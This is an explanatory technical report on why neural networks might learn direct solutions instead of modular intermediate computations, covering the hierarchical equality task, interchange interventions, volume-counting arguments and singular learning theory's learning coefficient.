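# Why neural networks might learn direct solutions rather than modular intermediate computations

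## What is the difference between a direct solution and one built from intermediate computations?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the program on examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right. The examples specify only the outputs, and for many tasks there is more than one way to compute them. To name the mother of the singer of a song, a person first works out who the singer is. A network might do the same, or it might go directly from question to answer without representing the singer as a separate item. People who work on AI safety care about the difference because they can inspect or alter an intermediate step only if the network has one.

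Suppose the answer for an input x is h(g(x)), where g(x) is a quantity that a network could compute first. If the network computes g(x) and uses it to produce the output, g(x) is an *intermediate computation*. A *module* is a part of the network that carries out one intermediate computation and can be changed or reused by an engineer without disturbing the rest. A *modular solution* produces the right outputs using one or more modules. A *direct solution* produces the right outputs without computing g(x) as a separate, usable variable.

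### Weights, layers and loss

Researchers call the adjustable numbers *weights*. A network does its arithmetic in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, a layer computes

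h = ReLU(xW + b)

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, which count as weights too. Each entry of h is a *unit*, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its *activation*. The next layer takes h as its input. Layers between the input and the output are *hidden* layers.

*Training loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. For a yes-or-no task, the loss on each example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. *Gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes those changes.

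Let w be a complete setting of the network's weights and L(w) the loss at that setting. The *low-loss set* contains every w with L(w) ≤ ε, where ε is a small value chosen in advance. The *parameter-function map* takes each w to the function the network computes with those weights. This map is many-to-one, because swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes w but leaves every output the same. The low-loss set therefore contains many points, and since they all fit the data about equally well, the data cannot determine which one training reaches. The network's layout, its starting weights and the tendencies of gradient descent determine that, and together they are called *inductive bias*.

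### One task, two networks

The running example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four items a, b, c and d, and the correct output is

y = ((a = b) = (c = d)).

The answer is TRUE if both pairs match or neither does, and FALSE if exactly one matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are TRUE, and (A, B, C, C) is FALSE. The psychologist David Premack used the task in the 1980s and suggested that success at it might depend on language. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that ordinary neural networks can learn it.

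A toy version is small enough to solve by hand in both ways. Let the items a, b, c and d be whole numbers from 1 to 4, which gives 256 possible inputs, and let u = a − b and v = c − d.

The modular network has three hidden layers:

1. Four units compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The first two add up to |u| and the other two to |v|.
2. Two units compute p = ReLU(1 − |u|) and q = ReLU(1 − |v|). Because the items are whole numbers, p is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise, and q does the same job for c and d.
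3. Two units compute ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), which add up to |p − q|.

The output is the score ½ − |p − q|, and a positive score means TRUE.

The direct network has a single hidden layer, and its score is

½ + 3|u| + 3|v| − 2|u + v| − 2|u − v|.

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so this network also has eight hidden units. The sum |u + v| + |u − v| is always twice the larger of |u| and |v|, so the score simplifies to ½ + 3 × (the smaller of |u| and |v|) − (the larger). If both pairs match, the score is ½. If only one pair matches, it is at most ½ − 1, which is negative. If neither matches, it is at least ½ + 3 − 3, which is positive. The network gets the sign right without first computing whether a = b and whether c = d and then comparing the two results.

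The two networks agree on all 256 inputs, so a network trained on those inputs could end up as either one. Outside that range, the two can disagree. On (1, 2, 1, 6), the modular network correctly outputs TRUE, while the direct network's score is ½ + 3 − 5, which is negative, so it outputs FALSE.

### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

People often describe a direct solution as "memorising". That runs together three separate questions about a network.

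A direct solution can be a general rule rather than a lookup table. A lookup table for the toy task would store 256 answers and could not handle any other input. The direct network above uses a formula, though a clumsy one, and would still be right on inputs held back from training. In their 2020 experiments, Geiger and colleagues tested every network on items that had never appeared in training, so stored answers would have been useless. A network with one hidden layer still solved hierarchical equality, though it needed nearly 100,000 examples. The rule it found could not be modular, because forming two verdicts and then comparing them takes more than one hidden layer.

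Adding a second hidden layer reduced the number of examples needed to somewhat over 20,000. Geiger and colleagues had expected an improvement because a deeper network has room to work out the pairs first. Extra depth allows intermediate steps but doesn't guarantee them. A deep network could use its layers for something else, or compute only "a = b" separately and do the rest in one step.

A network can compute an intermediate quantity without storing it in any single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons. The network must output TRUE only when both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of the two. The output layer adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8, and gets every case right. Rotating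 the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs, each on its own axis.

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how many steps they use, how separable those steps are, or both. For example, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one can also draw the activation of every hidden neuron as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from gradient descent. The evolved network comes close to having one component for each regularity of the image. The one from gradient descent is what the paper calls *fractured* (several disconnected pieces do the same job) and *entangled* (changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones). The comparison shows that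 correct output is poor evidence of well-organised internals, but it cannot establish what large networks look like inside, because this is a toy domain and the evolved network had an unusual history. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) starts from the same premise and trains a second network alongside the first to push it towards more regular internal structure.

### Reading a variable out, and swapping it

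If a network's output doesn't show which kind of solution it learned, researchers have to look inside the network. The older method is *probing*. A researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the intermediate quantity from them. If the probe can predict whether a = b, the activations contain that information.

Requiring only that an intermediate result be present in a network is a weak condition. As long as a layer preserves a and b in some form, a powerful enough probe can compare them itself. A network may also carry a signal that it never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is copied and given one extra neuron that encodes whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A probe would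 read gender perfectly from that neuron, even though the copy behaves identically to the original on every input.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network uses an intermediate variable to compute its output. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and records the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the variable. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the *base*, overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the calculation finish. If the part really holds "a = b", the output should follow from whether a equals b in the source and from the values of c and d in the base.

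The toy networks show how the test distinguishes the two kinds of solution. Suppose the base is (2, 2, 3, 3), where the answer is TRUE, and the source is (1, 2, 3, 3), where a and b differ. Replacing the base's result for whether a equals b with the source's should change the answer to FALSE. In the modular network, this changes p from 1 to 0, so the score becomes ½ − 1 and the answer changes as predicted. In the direct network, the natural candidates for holding this result are the two units that add up to |a − b|, and a probe reads the difference from them without error. But copying their values from the source raises the score to 3½, because the units for |u + v| and |u − v| still reflect the base's value of a. The answer therefore stays TRUE, contrary to the prediction.

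The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. On this task, guessing gives about 0.50, and 1.00 means that the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts under every swap.

In the 20-degree example, swapping single neurons fails even though the network represents the variables, because they lie along other axes. To address this, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer's activations while keeping the network's weights frozen. The researcher rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated dimensions, and rotates back.

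### Looking for "a = b" in a trained network

A contributor to an online AI-alignment forum built a version of this search for hierarchical equality, using a three-layer network in which each of the four items was a random list of four numbers. The search was meant to find "a = b" in some compact form. It did not, and the author could not tell whether the network skipped the comparison and went straight to the answer or the search was too weak. One result suggests the search was too weak. When the author replaced ReLU with a different non-linear function, the method began to fail even on the input layer, which certainly contained the information needed for "a = b". Because the method can miss a variable there, its failure to find one elsewhere does not show that the variable is absent. Geiger later told the author that the two comparisons should be separable if each gets 8 of the layer's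 16 dimensions.

The 2023 results from Geiger and colleagues support this. They trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy and tested three hypotheses about its intermediate variables. With 16 neurons per layer and 8 rotated dimensions per variable, the best interchange accuracies were as follows.

| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes both "a = b" and "c = d" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
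| Computes "a = b" only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only carries a forward | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

So this network forms both comparisons in its first layer, but it keeps them in separate directions rather than separate groups of neurons. A search over blocks of neurons in the same layer reached only 0.60, which is close to what we would see if the comparisons were absent. The size of the search space does not fully explain the forum author's failure either, because Geiger and colleagues already got 0.97 with two dimensions per variable. Looking in a later layer, or using a rotation that never converged on a good solution, would explain the failure at least as well.

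Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the supposed comparison was merely a and b stored side by side. They tried to split the "a = b" directions to find a part that held a alone, and got 0.51, no better than chance. The same check did find separately stored inputs in a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. In that model, a variable that looked like "this word implies that word" passed the swap test at 1.00, but then split almost perfectly, at up to 0.98, into the identities of the two words.

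The 1.00 is weaker evidence the more freedom the search had. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reran the equality experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. With rotations, they saw a similar pattern, including the collapse by the third layer. When they replaced rotations with flexible non-linear maps, the collapse vanished and nearly every layer appeared to contain both comparisons. The most flexible maps scored above 0.80 even on untrained networks with random weights. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. A flexible enough map, like a strong enough probe, can therefore itself perform the computation it was supposed to detect.

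Rotations are much less flexible. Geiger and colleagues found that their search on small random networks did no better than chance until the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, so the 1.00 is unlikely to be an artifact of the search. But in 2026 Sutter and colleagues showed that even linear maps can mislead. If one direction in a layer represents a feature without affecting the output, and an unrelated direction controls the output, a map that combines the two will pass the swap test even though the network never connects them. They found such "parasite features" in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

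Given the failed split and the random-network check, the stepwise interpretation of the small equality network is still the best one. It is harder to show that a network does not compute an intermediate step. Before reporting that a network skips "a = b", researchers should run the same search on a network known to compute it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides one for this task, a fully connected network with 24 hidden neurons and weights set by hand to compare the pairs first.

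## Are there more direct solutions than modular ones?

A search inside a trained network can miss a module that is there, so it helps to know what to expect before looking. One way to form an expectation is to count the solutions of each kind. If nearly all the weight settings that fit the data are direct solutions, a training procedure that is equally likely to reach any of them will almost always end at a direct one. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern, in which there are "many more Xs than Ys", so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

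Weights vary continuously, so infinitely many settings implement each kind of solution, and counting them is useless. People instead compare *volume*, the share of all weight settings, under a stated distribution, that implements a given kind of solution.

### From a subset to a tiny subset

The weak form of the argument is that modular solutions are a subset of all solutions, so they can't fill more volume than the whole set. This is true but almost useless, because a subset could fill a billionth of that volume or 99.9% of it.

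Predicting whether a network will learn a modular solution requires knowing what share of solutions are modular. The strong form of the argument is an estimate of this share, based on counting the conditions a modular solution must meet beyond fitting the data. For example, some units must ignore some of the inputs, and certain inputs must produce the same intermediate value. Suppose each condition requires some quantity to fall in a window that covers a fraction δ of the range it could otherwise take. If c such conditions are independent, the share of solutions that meet all of them is about δ^c. With ten conditions and δ = 0.1, that share is about 10⁻¹⁰.

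Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, relates volume to loss in a simple case. If moving a weight by w raises the loss by w², then keeping the loss below ε leaves an interval of length 2√ε. With d such weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Cutting the tolerated loss a hundredfold therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of ten for every constrained weight.

Biologists have made the same argument about evolution. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) modelled a gene network as two matrices, A and B, applied one after the other to a list of signals. In one version the goal is AB = I, where I is the identity, so every signal comes out unchanged. Modular solutions give each signal its own channel, which makes both matrices diagonal. But any invertible A works if B is its inverse, so one matrix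 can mix the signals arbitrarily and the other can unmix them. Modular solutions therefore have *measure zero* among all solutions, meaning their share is exactly zero.

Allowing some tolerance makes the share of modular solutions positive but still tiny. With four signals, A has 16 entries and determines B. For A to be diagonal, the 12 off-diagonal entries must be zero. If an entry counts as zero when it is within a tenth of the usual range, the share is about 10⁻¹². Letting the signals swap channels multiplies this by 24, which raises it only to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

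Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, also argue that modular solutions are a tiny share of those available to a neural network. They trained a network with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. They call modular solutions "vanishing subspaces", because the early layers can mix the inputs and the later layers can undo the mixing. Without noise in its neurons, the network learned a mixed solution. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023) describes modular structures in networks of on-off switches as "a vanishing fraction of configuration space". In both papers, though, modules appeared once the researchers added the right kind of noise, so modular solutions can still arise even if they are a tiny share of the possibilities.

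### How many conditions are there really?

The formula δ^c is very sensitive to c, and c is easy to get wrong.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a module. In the example with four signals, c is 12 if each signal must have its own unit. But a network can keep its variables separate without giving each one its own neuron, as the small equality network of Geiger and colleagues did. If an engineer may undo any invertible linear mixing before looking for the signals, then every solution of AB = I keeps all four signals separate, c falls to 0, and the modular share rises from zero to 100%. Some of the volume counted as non-modular in the argument may therefore belong to modular solutions written in unfamiliar axes.

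The conditions also have to be independent. If A is diagonal and AB = I, then B must be diagonal too, so its 12 zeros add no further conditions. Counting all 24 zeros would give 10⁻²⁴, which is too small by a factor of a trillion.

A third mistake is to count the weights that a structure fixes and forget the ones it leaves free. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that depends on the free weights. They ask how likely a network is to compute exactly the same function as a narrower "teacher" network if each of its weights is chosen at random from Q possible values. One way to match the teacher is to copy its weights into a few units and give every other unit an outgoing weight of zero. Each copied or zeroed weight multiplies the probability by 1/Q. The incoming weights of the switched-off units don't reduce the probability,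 because they no longer affect the output.

For example, suppose a teacher with 2 hidden units and a network with 100 both take 10 inputs. The network has 1,100 weights. Matching the teacher fixes 20 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones, and the other 980 can take any value. A solution that needed all 100 units would leave far fewer weights free. So a modular solution that uses fewer units than the direct solutions can fill more volume despite its extra conditions. Direct solutions also have conditions. The direct network for the equality task gives the right answers only if its coefficients 3, 3, −2 and −2 stay roughly in proportion.

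*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that this balance tends to favor modular solutions, because harmless changes to the weights can be combined in more ways when they don't interfere with each other. Suppose two weights each range from −1 to 1. If each can change freely whatever the other does, every point in the square of possible values fits the data. If changing one is harmless only while the other is close to zero, so that a good fit requires |w₁w₂| ≤ 0.01, only about 5.6% of the square fits. Parts of a network that interact weakly are more like the first case. The paper limits its claim to "all else equal", and all else may not be equal, since a modular solution might need more weights. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) argues that in layered networks the balance depends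 sharply on width and depth.

### More ways is not the same as more volume

Solutions that do a task in steps could fill more volume in parameter space than solutions that do it directly, even if there are far fewer of them.

In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina calculated how many internal representations fit the training data, and how much weight space each takes up, for networks with one layer of hidden units that each output +1 or −1. An *internal representation* is the complete list of hidden outputs on all the training examples. The total volume of weight space that fits the data is the sum of the volumes of all the internal representations that give the right answers. One of their networks multiplies its hidden outputs together to get the answer. With three hidden units, four of the eight possible hidden patterns give any particular answer,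 so P training examples allow up to 4^P internal representations. Past a certain amount of data, the most numerous representations are also the smallest, each with almost no volume, and most of the total volume comes from a less numerous group of larger ones.

Volume in turn depends on the distribution. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint at random in the disc.

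The choice of distribution is less arbitrary for neural networks than for chords, because engineers draw the starting weights from a known distribution, and Buzaglo and colleagues chose theirs to resemble it. But training then changes the weights, and how it changes them can affect which solutions it reaches. Friedlander and colleagues simulated a simple case of evolution in which two numbers must add up to 1. When mutations add random amounts to the numbers, the population spreads out along the whole line of solutions. When mutations multiply the numbers by random amounts, the population gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because multiplication changes a number close to zero very little. In the problem with two tables, multiplicative mutations led to diagonal tables, whose share of the solutions is zero by the ordinary count.

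Gradient descent may or may not behave like a random draw from the low-loss set. In Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry's discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Dmitry argues that modularity comes from what gradient descent can find rather than from the volume of the low-loss set that modular solutions occupy.

### What reuse does to the count

So far each module has served a single purpose. If several outputs use the same intermediate result, the comparison between the number of direct and modular solutions can reverse. A small model, original to this report, shows by how much.

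The model network has two stages. The first stage assigns each input one of m codes at random. Each of T output heads then looks up the code in its own random table, which lists a 0 or a 1 for every code. The data may specify the same answer for two inputs at every head, even if that answer differs from head to head. If two such inputs share a code, the first stage has computed something they have in common, and every head uses it. If they have different codes, each head's table must have the correct entry for both codes separately.

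1. Two random codes are the same with probability 1/m and different with probability (m − 1)/m.
2. If the codes are the same, each head needs one correct table entry. The chance is ½ per head, or 2^−T for all of them.
3. If the codes are different, each head needs two correct entries. The chance is ¼ per head, or 4^−T for all of them.

Among the settings that give the right answers, the odds of a shared code against separate codes are

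(1/m × 2^−T) ÷ ((m − 1)/m × 4^−T) = 2^T/(m − 1).

The table gives the resulting share of correct settings in which the two inputs have the same code.

| | 1 head | 3 heads | 6 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 codes | 22% | 53% | 90% | 99.3% |
| 64 codes | 3% | 11% | 50% | 94% |
| 1,024 codes | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% | 50% |

If the code consists of n on-off units, there are 2^n codes and the odds of sharing are close to 2^(T − n). Each extra unit therefore halves the odds, which favours the direct solution, and each extra head doubles them, which favours the module. The table also shows that we can learn little from the weak form of the argument. In both the bottom-left and top-right corners, the settings with a shared code are a subset of the correct settings, but the subset is 0.2% of the total in one corner and 99.3% in the other.

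Combinations of inputs can act as heads, just as separate outputs can. In the equality task, suppose the first stage receives only a and b and produces a code, and the second stage looks up the answer from that code together with c and d. The items range from 1 to 4, so there are 16 combinations of c and d, and each one acts as a head. The correct answer for (1, 1) is the same as for (2, 2) in all 16. With eight codes, the odds in favour of the two pairs sharing a code are 2¹⁶/7, or more than 9,000 to 1.

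That figure is far too high for a real network. Unlike the entries in a lookup table, a few weights in the later layers determine many answers at once, so 16 correct answers are not 16 independent coincidences. The model also has a built-in place for the intermediate result, which a network with a single hidden layer lacks. Reuse helps only when the output heads all allow the same inputs to be treated alike, because two inputs cannot share a code if even one head must give different answers for them.

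Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that fewer internal representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. In the model above, an extra head also shrinks both volumes. It removes half of the settings with a shared code and three quarters of those with separate codes, so the module's share of the remaining settings grows.

Some experimental evidence suggests that extra tasks push networks towards a common representation. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), researchers trained models on up to seven geometric tasks about the positions of 5,075 cities. Models trained on several tasks ended up with similar internal maps even when they had no tasks in common. Some tasks, which the paper calls divergent, interfered with later attempts to add new cities to the map. Finding similar maps is weaker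 evidence for modular solutions than finding modules would be, because two networks can hold the same map without having a separable part that computes it.

Reuse also saves data. Baxter's PhD thesis, *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), considers a learner that uses one representation for n tasks. If the representation is much harder to learn than the part specific to each task, the number of examples needed per task can fall by up to a factor of n.

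### Functions with many decompositions

Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, offers a count that seems to favour modules even without reuse. A network with l layers computes its function f as a chain of layer functions f₁, …, f_l. Many different chains can produce the same f. To find N(f), the number of weight settings that compute f, multiply the numbers of settings for the layers in each chain, then add up over all the chains:

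N(f) = Σ N(f₁) × N(f₂) × … × N(f_l).

A random draw of weights is more likely to produce a function that breaks down into layers in many ways, because each way adds a term to the function's probability.

The smallest interesting case has four inputs, four codes and one binary output. The first stage can assign codes in 4⁴ = 256 ways and the second can assign outputs to codes in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which makes 4,096 settings. They compute only 16 different functions, an average of 256 settings per function, but the distribution is far from even. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, derives the exact counts for an equivalent system. Each of the two constant functions has 680 settings, each of the eight functions that single out one input has 216, and each of the six that split the inputs into two pairs has 168.

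The count for "always TRUE" shows where the excess comes from. If the second stage maps all four codes to TRUE, all 256 first stages work. There are 4 ways to map exactly three codes to TRUE, and each works with the 3⁴ = 81 first stages that avoid the remaining code, giving 324 settings. Mapping exactly two codes to TRUE gives 6 × 16 = 96 settings, and mapping exactly one gives 4 × 1 = 4. The total is 256 + 324 + 96 + 4 = 680. The bias gets stronger with more layers, and Fink shows that in a deep enough network almost every setting computes a constant.

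This is a bias towards certain functions, whereas a preference for modular solutions would have to be a bias towards certain ways of computing the same function. If the training data cover every possible input, direct and modular solutions compute the same function and count towards the same N(f), so its size can't favour either. The bias can only affect what the network does on inputs that the training data don't cover.

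The sum also includes chains that don't really decompose the problem into parts. For example, the first stage might give each of the four inputs its own arbitrary code and leave the second stage to compute the whole answer. The sum counts such a chain the same as one whose first stage computes a useful intermediate result. We can separate the two by counting the clean settings, in which all inputs with the same answer share one code. The last column of this table is again an original count.

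| Function | Settings for each | Clean settings |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 680 | 32 (5%) |
| One input singled out | 216 | 48 (22%) |
| Two and two | 168 | 48 (29%) |

The functions most likely to come up in a random draw have the smallest share of clean settings. Most of the 680 settings that produce "Always TRUE" have a first stage that maps the inputs to several codes, which doesn't affect the output because those codes all lead to the same answer.

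If the four inputs are the possible values of two bits, testing whether the bits are equal is one of the two-and-two functions, so it is among the least favoured. Only 29% of its settings are clean. Adding heads changes this share much more than adding decompositions does. If three heads must each output whether the bits are equal, using their own tables, the share rises to 65%. With ten heads it is 99.6%.

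## How much room do modular solutions take up in a layered network?

The counts so far used lookup tables and pairs of matrices. For networks with several layers of neurons, the two main arguments point in opposite directions. Do and colleagues calculate that modular solutions' share of the low-loss set shrinks toward zero as a network gets wider. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior, suggests that modular solutions get extra room. Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about the neurons a solution doesn't need.

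### A share that shrinks with width

Do and colleagues consider a task made of P simple steps, called primitives, each of which takes at most d₀ inputs. The equality task has three: compare a with b, compare c with d, and compare the two verdicts. Each step takes two inputs, so P = 3 and d₀ = 2. The network has L hidden layers of W neurons each. A weight setting is *compositional* if no neuron has more than d₀ non-zero incoming weights. The paper then defines

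ρ(W, L) = (volume of compositional settings with loss up to ε) ÷ (volume of all settings with loss up to ε).

If training picked a point from the low-loss set at random, ρ would be the chance of a compositional one. The paper's result on width is the bound

ρ ≤ W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1))),

from which it concludes that ρ goes to zero as W grows, for any network with at least two hidden layers.

ρ peaks at L* = ⌈log₂(P + 1)⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A binary tree with L levels has at most 2^L − 1 nodes, so a shallower network cannot fit all P steps and ρ is zero. Each layer beyond L* divides the bound by W^P. For the equality task, L* is 2, and at the smallest width the paper allows, W = P × d₀ = 6, each extra layer divides the bound by 216. The lower limit on depth is correct for this task, where a modular solution needs at least two hidden layers.

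The argument about width has more serious problems. Taken literally, the definition requires most incoming weights to be exactly zero, which makes ρ zero at every width in the range. The proof uses a looser condition, in which each primitive has its own neuron in the first layer and the weights of the other W − P neurons can vary freely as long as those neurons stay inactive.

The printed bound also rises as the network widens, although the paper says it falls. With two hidden layers, W!/(W − P)! is roughly W^P, which is also the denominator, so the bound approaches 1. For P = 3, it is 0.56 at a width of 6 and 0.97 at a width of 96. The error is in the last line of the proof, which multiplies by an extra W^P. Without that factor, the denominator is W^(PL) and the bound falls as the paper claims. The paper's table of predicted values matches the corrected formula in its first two rows and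 neither formula after that.

| P | W | L | Printed formula | Repaired formula | Value the paper lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Elsewhere the paper claims that ρ approaches 1 at the best width and depth, and that training must therefore end in a compositional solution wherever it starts. The listed values contradict this, since they are all below 5%. An upper bound also could not support the claim, because it only limits how large ρ can be.

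Even the repaired bound uses different counting rules for the two volumes. For compositional solutions, it counts only the ways to place the primitives in the first layer, about W^P. For all solutions, it counts placements in every layer, which gives W^(PL). But a compositional network also has to carry its results through the later layers, and each of those layers offers about W^P ways to choose the neurons that do this. Including those choices would multiply the numerator by about W^(P(L−1)), which would cancel the whole decline.

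The biggest limitation for our question is that the proof assumes every low-loss solution computes all P primitives. The bound therefore compares tidy arrangements of the primitives with untidy ones, in which primitives appear in odd places or several times. It does not count direct solutions, which never compute the primitives.

### What the trained networks did

Do and colleagues tested the formula on a small task. The input is three switches, each 0 or 1, and the output is an 8-by-8 picture that sums the stripe patterns of the switches that are on. They trained networks of six widths, from 3 to 96, with one to seven hidden layers. They called a network compositional if its first-layer neurons mostly responded to one switch each. The share of compositional networks peaked at the predicted width of 6 and fell in wider networks. The peak in depth was broader than predicted, covering two to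 four layers.

This is weak support because each combination of width and depth had only ten runs, and the chart is captioned as a placeholder for a larger set. If the true success rate for one combination were 50%, ten runs would give between two and eight successes about 98% of the time.

The task is also a poor test of intermediate computation, because it doesn't need any. The picture is a weighted sum of the switches, so a network with no hidden layers could produce it. A network with a single hidden layer of three neurons, each passing on one switch, would solve the task exactly and count as compositional, even though, according to the theory, no such solution exists at that depth. The measure also averages over every first-layer neuron that is ever active, whether or not it affects the output, so a wide network with three such neurons and dozens of irrelevant ones could fail to count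 as compositional.

The other experiments used networks that draw pictures, as in the comparison of evolved and trained networks by Kumar and colleagues. Do and colleagues developed a pruning method that finds pairs of neurons in the same layer whose outputs are similar across the image, deletes one of each pair, retrains the network, and repeats. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons produced cleaner and more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that kept about as many weights did not have this effect, which suggests that which connections remained mattered more than how many.

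To measure this, they changed each remaining weight by 0.5, one at a time, and asked an AI model that can read images whether the picture still showed the same thing. The *compositional score* is the share of weights that pass this test. On pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, the standard methods scored 0.00 every time. Similarity-based pruning scored between 0.05 and 0.07 in its weakest setting, and better training algorithms raised the score.

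The score measures how many weights can change without ruining the picture, not whether the network works in separable steps. A weight that does nothing passes automatically. The paper's description of the test is also inconsistent. In the text, "Yes" means that the picture is still the same, but in answer to the printed prompt it would mean that the picture has changed in a meaningful way.

The skull network showed clean structure with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. The formula cannot explain this pattern, even though the pattern looks like the predicted peak. For L* to be 12, the skull would need between 2,048 and 4,095 primitives, and the network would need layers at least twice that wide, but these networks had only a few thousand weights in total. Perhaps drawing the skull takes a long chain of steps rather than a balanced tree, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

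The paper also reports that compositional solutions sat in flatter parts of the loss landscape than fractured ones at every width and depth tested. Weights in a flatter region can move further before the loss rises, so each compositional solution should take up more room. This is at odds with the paper's own volume count, because the proof gives every arrangement the same volume.

### The learning coefficient

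Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, provides a way to compare how much room different solutions have. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For smooth enough models, when ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the tolerated loss multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so a solution with a lower λ keeps a larger fraction of its volume as the tolerated loss shrinks.

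An example with two weights, each between −1 and 1, is enough to show what λ measures. The possible pairs of weights form a square, and the last two columns give the share of that square that fits.

| Loss | λ | m | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |

In the first row both weights matter, and each adds ½ to λ. In the second row w₂ has no effect, so it adds nothing. The third row, the earlier case of two weights that interfere with each other, has the same λ as the second row, with some extra room from the multiplicity. When every weight either raises the loss quadratically or has no effect, λ is half the number of weights that matter. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore calls 2λ the effective parameter count.

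The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of weight settings and reweights each one by how well it predicts the data. After n training examples, the total weight on a region around a solution is about e^(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

Here L is the solution's average loss. The λ log n term follows from the volume formula. After n examples, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have almost no weight left. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

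If two solutions have the same loss but one has a learning coefficient 10 lower, then with a million examples their free energies differ by 10 × log(10⁶), or 138 nats (units of natural logarithm). This favours the roomier solution, the one with the lower coefficient, by a factor of 10⁶⁰. But if its average loss were only 0.00014 higher per example, that advantage would disappear, because the nL term grows much faster with n than λ log n does.

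Researchers can compute λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the known cases and derives an upper bound for a broader class. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by adding noise to the weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports such estimates for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, which suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of the models even when the true λ is unknown.

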